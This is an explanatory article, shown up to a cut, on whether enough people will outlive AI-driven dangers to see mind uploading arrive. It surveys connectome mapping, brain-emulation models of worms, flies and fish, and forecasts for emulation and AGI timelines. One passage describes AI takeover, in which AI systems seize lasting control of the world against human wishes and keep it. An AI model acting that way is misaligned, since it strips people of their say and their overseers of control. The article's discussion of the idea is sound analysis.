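# Will enough people survive AI-driven risks to see mind uploading arrive?

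## What does it mean to survive until uploading arrives?

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for moving a person's mind into a computer by scanning the brain in very fine detail and running a working copy of it as software. Nobody has yet done this with any brain, not even a worm's. A mind in software need not die with its body, but anyone who hopes for that has to live until the technology exists. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a disaster that kills a large part of humanity first, but it might also make uploading arrive sooner by doing much of the research. How many people live to see uploading depends on both effects, and on what "survive" and "arrive" mean.

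### A patient and her scan

Some decades from now, a woman of eighty with a failing heart might enter a hospital that offers uploading. In her last months, doctors record the electrical activity of as many of her brain cells as their instruments can reach. When she dies, technicians preserve the structure of her brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice under a microscope. Software follows each neuron, or nerve cell, from slice to slice to build a complete map of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome. The map is static, so programmers add update rules, which determine how neurons and their connections change over time, as when a person learns something. Then somebody starts the program, gives it a simulated body and asks it what her childhood kitchen looked like.

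*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of recording, slicing and modelling for brains in general, and leaves the preservation of personality out of its scope. Its distinction between simulation and emulation explains why the question about the kitchen matters. A chatbot trained on the woman's diaries could answer in her style, but if the diaries never mentioned the kitchen, it would probably make one up. Zanichelli and colleagues class that as a simulation, because it matches a brain's output without reproducing the process behind it. A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces how a brain works from its wiring and the behaviour of its cells, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Uploading, strictly, is whole brain emulation of one particular person, with that person's memories and character,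 so even a very good chatbot imitation of a dead person does not count.

The scan, as researchers now conceive it, destroys the brain. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined gentler methods: tiny devices that each learn the behaviour of one neuron and then replace it, and a scanner that could record every connection from outside the skull. He did not expect such a scanner soon, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, non-invasive imaging still cannot pick out single neurons. A person therefore could not undergo the scan and then return to their biological life. But they need not be alive when the software first runs. Some people propose brain preservation, which means fixing or cooling a brain at death so that its structure lasts for possible later revival or uploading.

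Philosophers dispute whether an upload would be the same person as the original. On what Chalmers calls the optimistic view, the person survives a destructive scan, while on the pessimistic view the person dies and leaves a digital twin. The number of people alive on a given date is the same whichever view is right, so researchers can study it without settling the dispute.

### What would count as arrival

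Three different events could earn the headline "uploading has arrived", and decades might separate them.

The first human emulation is likely to be generic, meaning a human brain in software that draws on data from many brains and reproduces no particular person. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons expects this because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many organisms to get enough of it. His optimistic date for a first human emulation, the late 2040s, refers to a generic one. He calls copying a whole identity onto a computer "yet another step up the speculation ladder". A generic emulation could be enormously useful to medicine, but it would not let a dying patient survive as an upload.

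Even this first event is hard to define precisely. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" once it includes 90% of the neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so a model could leave out more than 8 billion and still count. They add that a model can meet their minimum criteria for an emulation without being faithful to the original.

The next event is the first upload of a specific person. The software has to preserve her memories and character, and somebody has to check that it does. Jeffrey Brown, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no agreed standard for when a brain model is good enough. He also warns that people could harm themselves by giving up their health for a digital model that is not really them. If the scan destroys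 the brain, a living volunteer whose upload fails would die.

Most people who hope to be uploaded would have to survive past the first upload, until uploading is widely available. Price alone could delay that for a long time. Extrapolating simply from mice, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars and each later one tens of billions. At those prices, only a few governments and very rich people could pay for a scan, and everyone else would keep dying at the usual rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts that rate at about 170,000 people a day, so about 620 million people would die if a public service came ten years after the first upload.

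### Who would have to survive

"Survive" also has three meanings. The first is whether the human species still exists when uploading arrives, which is a yes-or-no question. The second is whether a given person alive now lives until then, and the answer is a probability that depends heavily on the person's age. The third is how many people exist at that date, a count that includes everyone born in the meantime. For the second meaning, we call the people alive now "today's living" to distinguish them from whoever is alive later.

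Suppose that humanity avoids every disaster, that medicine makes no great advance against ageing, and that uploading opens to everyone in 2125. Humanity has survived, and the world may hold ten billion healthy, prosperous people who can all use the technology. But the youngest people alive today would be 98 or 99, and almost nobody who was alive in 2026 would be left. Suppose instead that an AI disaster kills a third of humanity in 2040 and that uploading opens to all the survivors in 2045. By then, ordinary deaths would have taken somewhat more than a billion of today's eight billion people and the disaster a third of the rest, leaving a little more than half alive. Although the second scenario is far worse for the world, it is far better for people alive today if what they care about is reaching uploading.

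The philosopher Bostrom makes a related distinction between two ways of judging such outcomes. A person-affecting view considers only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also gives weight to future generations who may never exist. He notes that individual deaths stand out on the person-affecting view and the extinction of the species on the impersonal one. He also estimates that people alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, based on a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. With present medicine, a typical person alive today would therefore die in the 2060s. Whether uploading arrives before or after that decade matters greatly to people alive today but hardly at all to the species.

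### The dangers on the way

Forecasters usually define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a similar threshold for its panel's forecasts, the death within five years of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, a death toll without precedent in absolute numbers. Ordinary causes kill roughly 310 million people in five years at today's rate. Because the definition sets only a minimum, it covers both an event that nine in ten people survive and one that nobody survives. A forecast of "catastrophe" therefore does not by itself indicate how many people would survive.

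Extinction means the death of everyone, or of so many that the species cannot recover. To make forecasts checkable, some surveys set the threshold at 5,000 survivors. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of forecasts from 2023, has a much looser category of near extinction, which requires the population to fall by at least 95% within 25 years. That could leave 400 million people alive, and they might well resume work on uploading. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the experts in one of its tournaments thought a catastrophe from any cause was more than three times as likely as extinction by 2100.

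An AI takeover is different because it does not by definition involve any deaths. The term means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes several things people might lose in a takeover, including their say over where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement) and their capacity to find food and shelter and build a decent life (incapacitation). People could lose their say and go on living for centuries. Bales does see a link to extinction, because many important decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues, and a takeover would remove that safeguard. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* stresses permanence, since an AI that took control for its own long-term purposes would keep it.

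An AI takeover complicates a count of survivors because it might leave eight billion people alive in a world where uploading exists but the systems in charge do not offer it to them. Those people would have survived until uploading arrived, in two senses of that phrase, but would never get to use it. A catastrophe could also happen without a takeover, because people could use AI to kill billions while remaining in control of it.

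How a danger spreads over time matters as much as its size. Suppose the woman with the failing heart could have had a bypass operation years earlier. The operation carried a serious risk of death, but she would have faced it only once. Without it, she faced a small chance of a fatal heart attack every day, and those chances added up. Bostrom uses this comparison for the choice between building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly everything, and going without it. The risk of the operation corresponds to transition risk, which comes once, when people first build or deploy advanced AI. The risk of leaving the heart untreated corresponds to annual risk, which recurs every year and so adds up the longer people wait.

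The arithmetic of annual risk is short. If the chance of disaster in any one year is r, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of 1% a year leaves a 67% chance of getting through 40 years, so the accumulated danger is 33%. A transition risk of 10% is 10% whether people face it next year or in 40 years' time, unless they use the interval to make the transition safer. (Other writers call annual risk "state risk". For the one-off kind, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has "step risk" where the philosopher Toby Ord has "transition risk", as a note in *a simple model of agi deployment risk* records.)

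Some dangers are of both kinds. Nuclear weapons were invented once, but every year since then there has been a chance that somebody would use them. Advanced AI could be similar, with one dangerous period when it first appears and a lasting danger of misuse afterwards.

The two kinds of risk also matter differently to individuals and to the species. For an individual, the largest annual risk is ordinary death from disease and old age, which becomes more likely with age and is eventually certain. For the species, ordinary death is hardly a risk, since births make up for it. Someone who wants humanity to continue can therefore accept a long wait for a safer transition, but an eighty-year-old who wants to be uploaded would probably die before it ended.

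### How the two timelines connect

The date of uploading and the chance of an AI catastrophe before then both depend on how fast AI advances, so it would be a mistake to forecast them separately and multiply the results. The important threshold is AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, including brain research. Bostrom lists uploading among the more radical things that superintelligence might make possible, although his own argument requires only better medicine. Better medicine would matter here too, because if AI led to a cure for ageing, people alive today could wait for uploading in good health.

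How much AI would speed up brain research is disputed. Schons expects extraordinary acceleration in places but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical work on tissue that can go no faster than the chemistry allows. The Forecasting Research Institute found in mid-2026 that its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The futures in which uploading comes early are therefore likely to be the ones with more danger from AI, and people alive today would probably have to wait longer in the safer ones.

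A catastrophe could also delay uploading for those who survive it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A disaster that spared most of humanity might still scatter these researchers or leave survivors with more urgent things to fund.

Would advanced AI save more people by shortening the wait for uploading than it would kill by going wrong?

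## What has to work before a person can be uploaded?

How much AI could shorten the wait depends on how much work is left. To upload the woman with the failing heart, technicians would need a connectome of her brain and would have to identify the molecules that make one neuron behave differently from another. Researchers would have to supply equations for how neurons signal and change, and a computer large enough to run them. Several groups have built software models of worm and fly brains in roughly this way. According to Schons, though, no existing model has all the parts that an emulation needs, and most lack the ability to learn.

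### Preserving and imaging the brain

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after blood stops flowing, so technicians have to fix it promptly. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that slicing and imaging fixed tissue can take as long as necessary, whereas brain activity has to be recorded in a living animal. Technicians could in principle store a well-fixed human brain for decades before imaging it.

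The microscope has to show the thinnest branches of neurons and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. That takes a resolution of roughly 10 to 15 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and that images of a human brain would fill two to three thousand times as much. New compression methods can shrink such data by up to 128 times.

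Nearly every detailed connectome so far comes from electron microscopes. They resolve synapses well, but they are slow for anything as large as a mammal's brain, and their grey images show a cell's shape but very little of its chemistry. Light microscopes can show chemistry, using fluorescent dyes that researchers attach to particular proteins, but they blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the brain tissue. Technicians infuse it with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells until the tissue is up to twenty times its normal width. At that size, a 200-nanometre blur covers only 10 nanometres of the original brain.

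In mouse cortex, expansion microscopy has reached a lateral resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is enough to trace all the neurons in a sample. Other expansion systems are fast enough to image an entire mouse brain, but at a lower resolution. Nobody has yet imaged a whole brain at both that speed and that resolution.

The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The US National Institutes of Health is funding an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Some accounts of the field nevertheless say that 20 electron microscopes have already scanned a whole mouse brain over four or five years. Those figures closely match a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of what it would take to map all 70 million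 neurons of a mouse. Schons reports that the estimate was 20 microscopes running for about five years, 500 petabytes of images and up to 17 years for the whole project.

### Tracing the neurons

The software that follows neurons from slice to slice makes two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into separate pieces, often because a slice was damaged or blurred, and a merge error joins parts of two different neurons. Both put errors in the wiring diagram, so people proofread the results by hand. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has many more branches. The Wellcome Trust estimates that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, while the imaging would cost at most $300 million.

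PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025, uses the shapes of neurons to reconstruct them from images. It first divides the image volume into short fragments, each almost certainly part of a single cell. It then tests ways to join them, and a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron in its curves, branches and proportions. The software rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons estimates that this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

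Brain maps still need a lot of proofreading. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that adding artificial mouse neurons to PATHFINDER's training data reduced errors by 4.4%. A second AI model generated these neurons, which human experts could not tell from real fragments. Januszewski and Rieger calculate that the improvement would save 157 years of one expert's work on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, PATHFINDER's output would have needed about 3,600 years of proofreading before this improvement, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger.

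E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which works as a barcode. Fluorescent antibodies stain the proteins in different colours, so if a neuron disappears at a damaged slice, software can look for a fragment with the same colours on the other side. Seeing the colours requires a light microscope, so the method fits well with expansion microscopy. Experiments have shown that the matching works in principle, but not yet across a whole brain.

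Many experts told Schons that they expect to solve proofreading soon. They may be right, since AI has already saved more labour in proofreading than in any other step, and it has more and more examples to learn from. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) still call proofreading the rate-limiting step in mapping connections. But they also released more than 716,000 decisions that expert proofreaders made on data from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained an AI model on them.

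### Turning a map into a model

A wiring diagram shows that one neuron connects to another, but not whether a signal makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire, or how strong and fast the effect is. These properties depend on molecules: the neurotransmitter the first neuron releases, the receptors that bind it, and the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Software can now predict the main neurotransmitter of most fly neurons from electron microscope images, and dyes in expanded tissue can reveal some receptors directly. Nobody knows how many kinds of molecule a model must include, but Schons warns that it could be hundreds.

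Next come the equations. The simplest in common use treats a neuron as a leaky store of electric charge, and modellers call it "leaky integrate-and-fire". If V is the voltage across the membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the input from other neurons and τ a time constant that sets how fast charge leaks away, then

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I.

In a basic model of a neuron, input raises the voltage and leakage brings it back toward its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, the voltage resets, and every neuron downstream receives an input whose size depends on the strength of the connection. More realistic models divide each neuron into many compartments and track its ion channels separately. Even a simple model neuron can have 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, and somebody has to find the right value for each.

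The best way to find out how neurons behave is to record them in a living brain, but this is close to impossible for large brains. The most complete recordings cover about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. In mice, the record is about a million neurons out of 70 million. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because light and electrodes can reach only a limited depth in living tissue. For a human brain, modellers would have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, wiring and molecules. The plan is to learn how to do this in small animals, where researchers can measure everything, and then apply the method to large ones. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". Human uploading may depend on it, because without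 it even a perfect scan of a human brain would be only a static image.

The last step, running the model, looks more manageable. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. They simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which took about ten hours. Most of the delay came from moving signals between processors, not from arithmetic. But the model resembled a human brain mainly in size. The researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show a single cell. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, when a real one has five to ten times as many. The simulation showed that computers can run a network that big, though slowly, but it could not test whether the network behaves like a person's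 brain, because nobody has the wiring diagram needed for that test.

### Worms, flies and fish

In small animals the models rest on real wiring, and there the evidence is better.

*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. The most complete model of the worm today is probably BAAIWorm, from 2024. Its makers built detailed versions of 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, compared five of these model neurons with electrical recordings from real cells, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. They then connected the network to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical, as a real one does, and removing connections impaired its forward movement. The model leaves out more than half of the neurons and nearly everything else that worms do, such as learning to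 avoid smells they associate with harm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that spread between cells without synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

The fruit fly has a far larger brain, and the FlyWire project published a complete map of it in 2024. The map comes from one adult female and contains 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In the same year, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used that wiring to build a model of feeding. They modelled every neuron with the leaky equation above, activated the neurons that detect sugar and let the signals spread. The neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts responded, and the firing patterns agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. A similar test worked for grooming. These results came from very crude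 model neurons, which shows that wiring carries a good deal of information about behaviour. But the group had to silence most of the virtual brain to stop it from interfering, and the model had no body and could not learn.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, gave it a body. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced the result, and a video of the insect walking to food, stopping to clean itself and starting to eat spread widely online. Andregg said the fly behaved with 91% accuracy but did not explain how Eon had measured this, and the figure does not appear in the technical account the company published two days later.

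That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined the Berkeley brain model with existing models of the fly's visual system and its body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensations to the brain model and commands back to the body. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity spreads through the connectome to certain neurons that normally carry signals from the brain to the body. A separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, then moves the legs. So the connectome determined when the fly groomed or turned, while other software largely determined how it moved. The team chose many of the links between the connectome and that software by hand. Eon calls vision "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected what the fly did. The company also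 says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

Within about two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues showed how little a walking fly proves. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports, they connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used machine learning to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for using six of them, and the skill must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, suspects that a random network would do as well. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a main builder of the Berkeley model, conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said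 that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. (Shiu is also one of the authors of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.)

The criticism applies most strongly to walking. The evidence for feeding and grooming is better, because the Berkeley group had tested those circuits without a body and without training them to produce the behaviour. Even for those circuits, a good control would be to shuffle the connections at random and see whether the fly still grooms at the right moments.

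One of Eon's difficulties was that its map stopped at the neck. Andregg noted that the company could not trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body. On 3 September 2026 an international team published a newer map, the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had first released it as a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. It includes the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, connected through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and 44 years of human labour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes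 another map, published in *Nature* in June, that traces how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body.

These are maps, not models, but within days people had animated the male fly in videos that showed it playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind the videos and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator said the system was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw.

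A larval zebrafish may be more useful than any fly for testing whether a brain model is right. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to a series of tasks, then preserved the same fish's brain and scanned it with an electron microscope. Researchers can therefore test a model built from that brain's wiring directly against its recorded activity. The recordings came out in 2025 as a contest in which programs predict the activity that comes next. Google Research reports that the first entries beat naive guesses but left room for improvement. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the team released a preliminary version of the combined data in September 2026. The fully proofread wiring is not yet available.

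### Why a model with fixed connections cannot learn

In both the Berkeley fly and the Eon fly, the connection strengths w never change. Suppose the woman's upload worked the same way and somebody asked about her childhood kitchen. The question would set off a burst of activity, which might lead to a correct answer if the scan had captured the right connections. The activity would fade within seconds or minutes, and because no connection strength had changed, the program would return to the state it was in before the question. Its operators could ask about the kitchen every morning for a year, and the upload would never remember having been asked before.

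A living brain keeps a trace because activity changes w. In a well-known pattern, a synapse becomes stronger when the first neuron fires just before the second and weaker when the order is reversed. Written as a formula, an update rule has this form:

change in w = f(activity of both neurons, chemical signals, time).

The hard part is finding f. Some changes last less than a second and others last hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on proteins the cell has to make, and on hormones, sleep and stress.

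To work out such a rule, a researcher needs to know how strong a synapse was, what then happened to it and how strong it became. The microscopes that show synapses best require dead, sliced tissue, so they can supply only one of these measurements. Comparing the brains of trained and untrained animals is of limited help because individuals differ even without training. In genetically identical worms of the same age, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can vary. Researchers can also grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and fix them at chosen moments, but a dish is a poor imitation of a brain. Live imaging can follow the same cells over time, but typically only for minutes or hours, and it mostly shows when neurons are active, not how strong their synapses are.

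One encouraging result came in September 2026, when a team led from Columbia University published a study of the elephantnose fish in *Nature*. They mapped a part of the hindbrain that the fish uses to process signals and combined the map with other information to work out how the circuit learns to predict sensations. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped with the mapping, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. If researchers already know a lot about what a circuit does, a still picture of it can thus reveal something about how it changes, but they lack that knowledge for most of the human brain.

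Small errors in the update rules could be hard to spot. People who take a strong sedative sometimes hold a sensible conversation and remember none of it the next day, which suggests that learning can fail while thinking carries on more or less normally. An upload with slightly wrong rules might likewise seem normal in its first interview, then change over weeks or months until its family no longer recognised it as the same person.

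### One particular brain

Pooling data from many brains makes a generic emulation easier to build. If a slice tears, researchers can fill the gap with typical wiring from other brains, and statistical errors tend to average out. The test is also easier to pass, since the model only has to behave like some member of the species.

An upload allows much less of this, although researchers would have to find the update rules only once if they are nearly the same in everyone. What makes the woman herself is presumably in the details that vary between brains, and averaging removes those. Nobody yet knows which of these details hold a memory of a kitchen and which are noise. Scanning her brain would also destroy the tissue, so technicians could not go back if they discovered afterward that they had needed to stain for one more protein.

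Checking the upload would be difficult too. An electrode implant can usually record up to about 1,000 neurons at a time, or roughly one in every 86 million in the brain. Nearly everything in the upload would therefore have to be inferred, and the person's family could judge it only by what it said and did.

The simulated fly's wiring comes from one individual insect, so in a sense it is already a personal upload. But the behaviours it reproduces, such as eating sugar and cleaning dust off its antennae, are common to all fruit flies. A more telling test would be to train an animal to fear a certain smell, preserve and scan its brain, and check whether the simulation also avoids that smell. None of the models described here has passed such a test.

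### The sceptics and their opponents

The oldest argument against uploading is that nobody has managed to emulate the worm C. elegans, although biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Direct evidence supports this. Researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched the others respond, in more than 23,000 pairs, and the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested. Some of the communication evidently bypasses synapses.

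Schons replies that the worm is a harder case than it looks. Its head swings so fast and its body bends so much that microscopes lose track of individual neurons, so nobody has ever had the data needed to set the equations. The worm may also be unusual, because many of its neurons use graded voltages where ours fire in pulses, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. This explains the failure fairly well but does not show that better data would lead to success. Deng does not oppose emulation. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal in action, and he thinks the worm is the best place to start.

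Turaga's doubts extend to larger brains. Connectomes leave out the electrical properties of neurons, the chemicals that adjust how neurons communicate, and the body. Few people in the field would disagree. Zanichelli and colleagues say much the same, and add that nobody knows whether glia, the brain's supporting cells, matter or how much molecular detail is enough. Researchers disagree about whether more measurement can fill these gaps or whether there will always be more to measure. Ila Fiete, who directs a centre for computational neuroscience at MIT, thinks that uploading could be possible and points to early models that infer what individual neurons do from the connectome. But she says those models rely on prior knowledge of the circuits, which researchers lack for most of the brain.

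Her colleague Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how uploading could be done with present knowledge, but adds "never say never". He worries more that even a complete account of the neurons would not easily explain why it feels like anything to be a person. Even with better microscopes, then, researchers could build a working emulation and still not know whether it had any experiences.

The more practical doubts can be tested by experiment. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If a model built from one fish's wiring and chemistry can predict what that fish did, and can then learn something new as a living fish would, the case that the method could work for people will be much stronger. If the model fails even with nearly complete data on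 a brain of about 100,000 neurons, it is hard to see how the method could work for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

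## When is uploading likely to arrive, with and without advanced AI?

Even if a simulated fish passes its tests in the early 2030s, a human brain has almost a million times as many neurons, and forecasts of when somebody will emulate one differ by most of a century. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but some forecasters are also predicting a generic emulation while others are predicting a copy of a particular person. They also make different assumptions about AI, since some expect superintelligence by 2030 and others imagine laboratories working much as they do now.

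### Forecasts at the ordinary pace of research

If researchers can first emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a young zebrafish's, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and the first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says that the mouse could easily take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which would put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2060s to the late 2090s. These dates are for a generic emulation, and he gives none for an upload of a particular person.

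Progress on the mouse brain will be an early sign of whether this schedule is realistic. Schons thinks recent advances make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute reports a slower estimate of another 10 to 15 years, which means the map might not be ready until about 2040. Because a map is only part of an emulation, the mouse would then use up most of Schons's ten spare years.

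The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human brain emulation will happen, likely in a few decades. The article presents the findings of the report that Schons led, so it is not a fully separate estimate.

Neuroscientists in general expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Invitations went to researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain, and to presenters at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. Engram researchers were offered $75 for about 20 minutes' work, and presenters $20, but only 33 of 273 engram researchers and 279 of 3,830 presenters replied. About a quarter of those who replied did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it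 less likely that uploading enthusiasts were especially eager to take part.

The researchers asked when somebody would first have emulated the whole brain of a worm, of a mouse and of a human. For each species, respondents gave the year by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that it would have happened. These were the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
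|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less exact than they look, because respondents had to pick from a list of years that went up in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 and someone who expected it in 2135 both had to choose 2125.

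The definition was also demanding, because an emulation's responses had to be indistinguishable from those of the particular brain it copied. The year 2125 is therefore a forecast for something close to an upload, which explains part of the gap between these neuroscientists and Schons. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because the neuroscientists expected emulating even a worm with some 300 neurons to take until about 2045, whereas Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish by about 2034.

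Many respondents doubted whether faithful emulation is possible. The researchers asked them to imagine having a complete map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings from the same animal. The median respondent saw a 62% chance that this would be enough, in theory, to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. But only about one in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

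The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, falls between the estimates of Schons and the neuroscientists. As of October 2025, 173 forecasters had given a median answer of November 2073 to the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019). The range around the median ran from January 2042 to 2207, so the forecasters disagreed widely. The question's title refers to "the human brain" rather than a person, so a generic emulation might well count.

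A 40-year-old in 2026 would be about 62 at Schons's date, 87 at the Metaculus median and 139 at the neuroscientists'.

None of these is strictly a forecast for a world without AGI. The neuroscientists' question did not mention AI, and Metaculus users can assume whatever they think likely about it. There are also two play-money markets, though neither is strong evidence. *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* is one of the few forecasts that exclude AGI. It stood at 38%, which fits Schons's optimistic date reasonably well, but only seven people had traded in it. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* does not exclude AGI, and requires the copy to keep the person's memory and personality. Its traders put the chance of that before 2040 at 10%.

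### Which comes first

In mid-2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system, a lower standard, was September 2027. A smaller group expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from under nine months to almost ten years. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence around January 2030, about ten months before the median date for general AI. Superintelligence can hardly arrive before general AI, so the groups must disagree or define these terms differently.

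Other forecasts are similar. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a team of forecasters published in 2025, describes how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. The team's own median dates at the time ranged from 2028 to 2035, a little later than in the scenario.

Forecasters give emulation almost no chance of arriving before AGI. The Metaculus range for AGI ends in 2036, and its range for a full human emulation begins in 2042. The idea that emulation would come first was once more popular. In 2016 a Metaculus user opened the question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, citing *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagined a society where emulated people arrive before any other human-level AI. The question resolves in emulation's favor if someone produces a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human by simulating a connectome before any other program matches most core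 human abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question lapses. In October 2025, 434 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of emulation coming first at 1%. By mid-2026 a separate question, on whether mind uploading would happen before AGI, stood at 0.5%.

These forecasts could be wrong, but emulation would arrive before AGI only if AGI came decades later than expected or brain research sped up enormously without it. The uploading dates that assume an ordinary pace of research therefore matter mainly if governments or companies hold AI back for a long time.

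### The shortest route from AGI to an upload

A 2026 memo on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how quickly work on uploading could go if AI did all the thinking. Its author, who used the AI model Claude for many of the calculations, supposes that superintelligence makes tracing and proofreading neurons almost free and designs experiments far better than people can. The remaining work would be on living cells and dead tissue, and most of the steps would have to be done in order.

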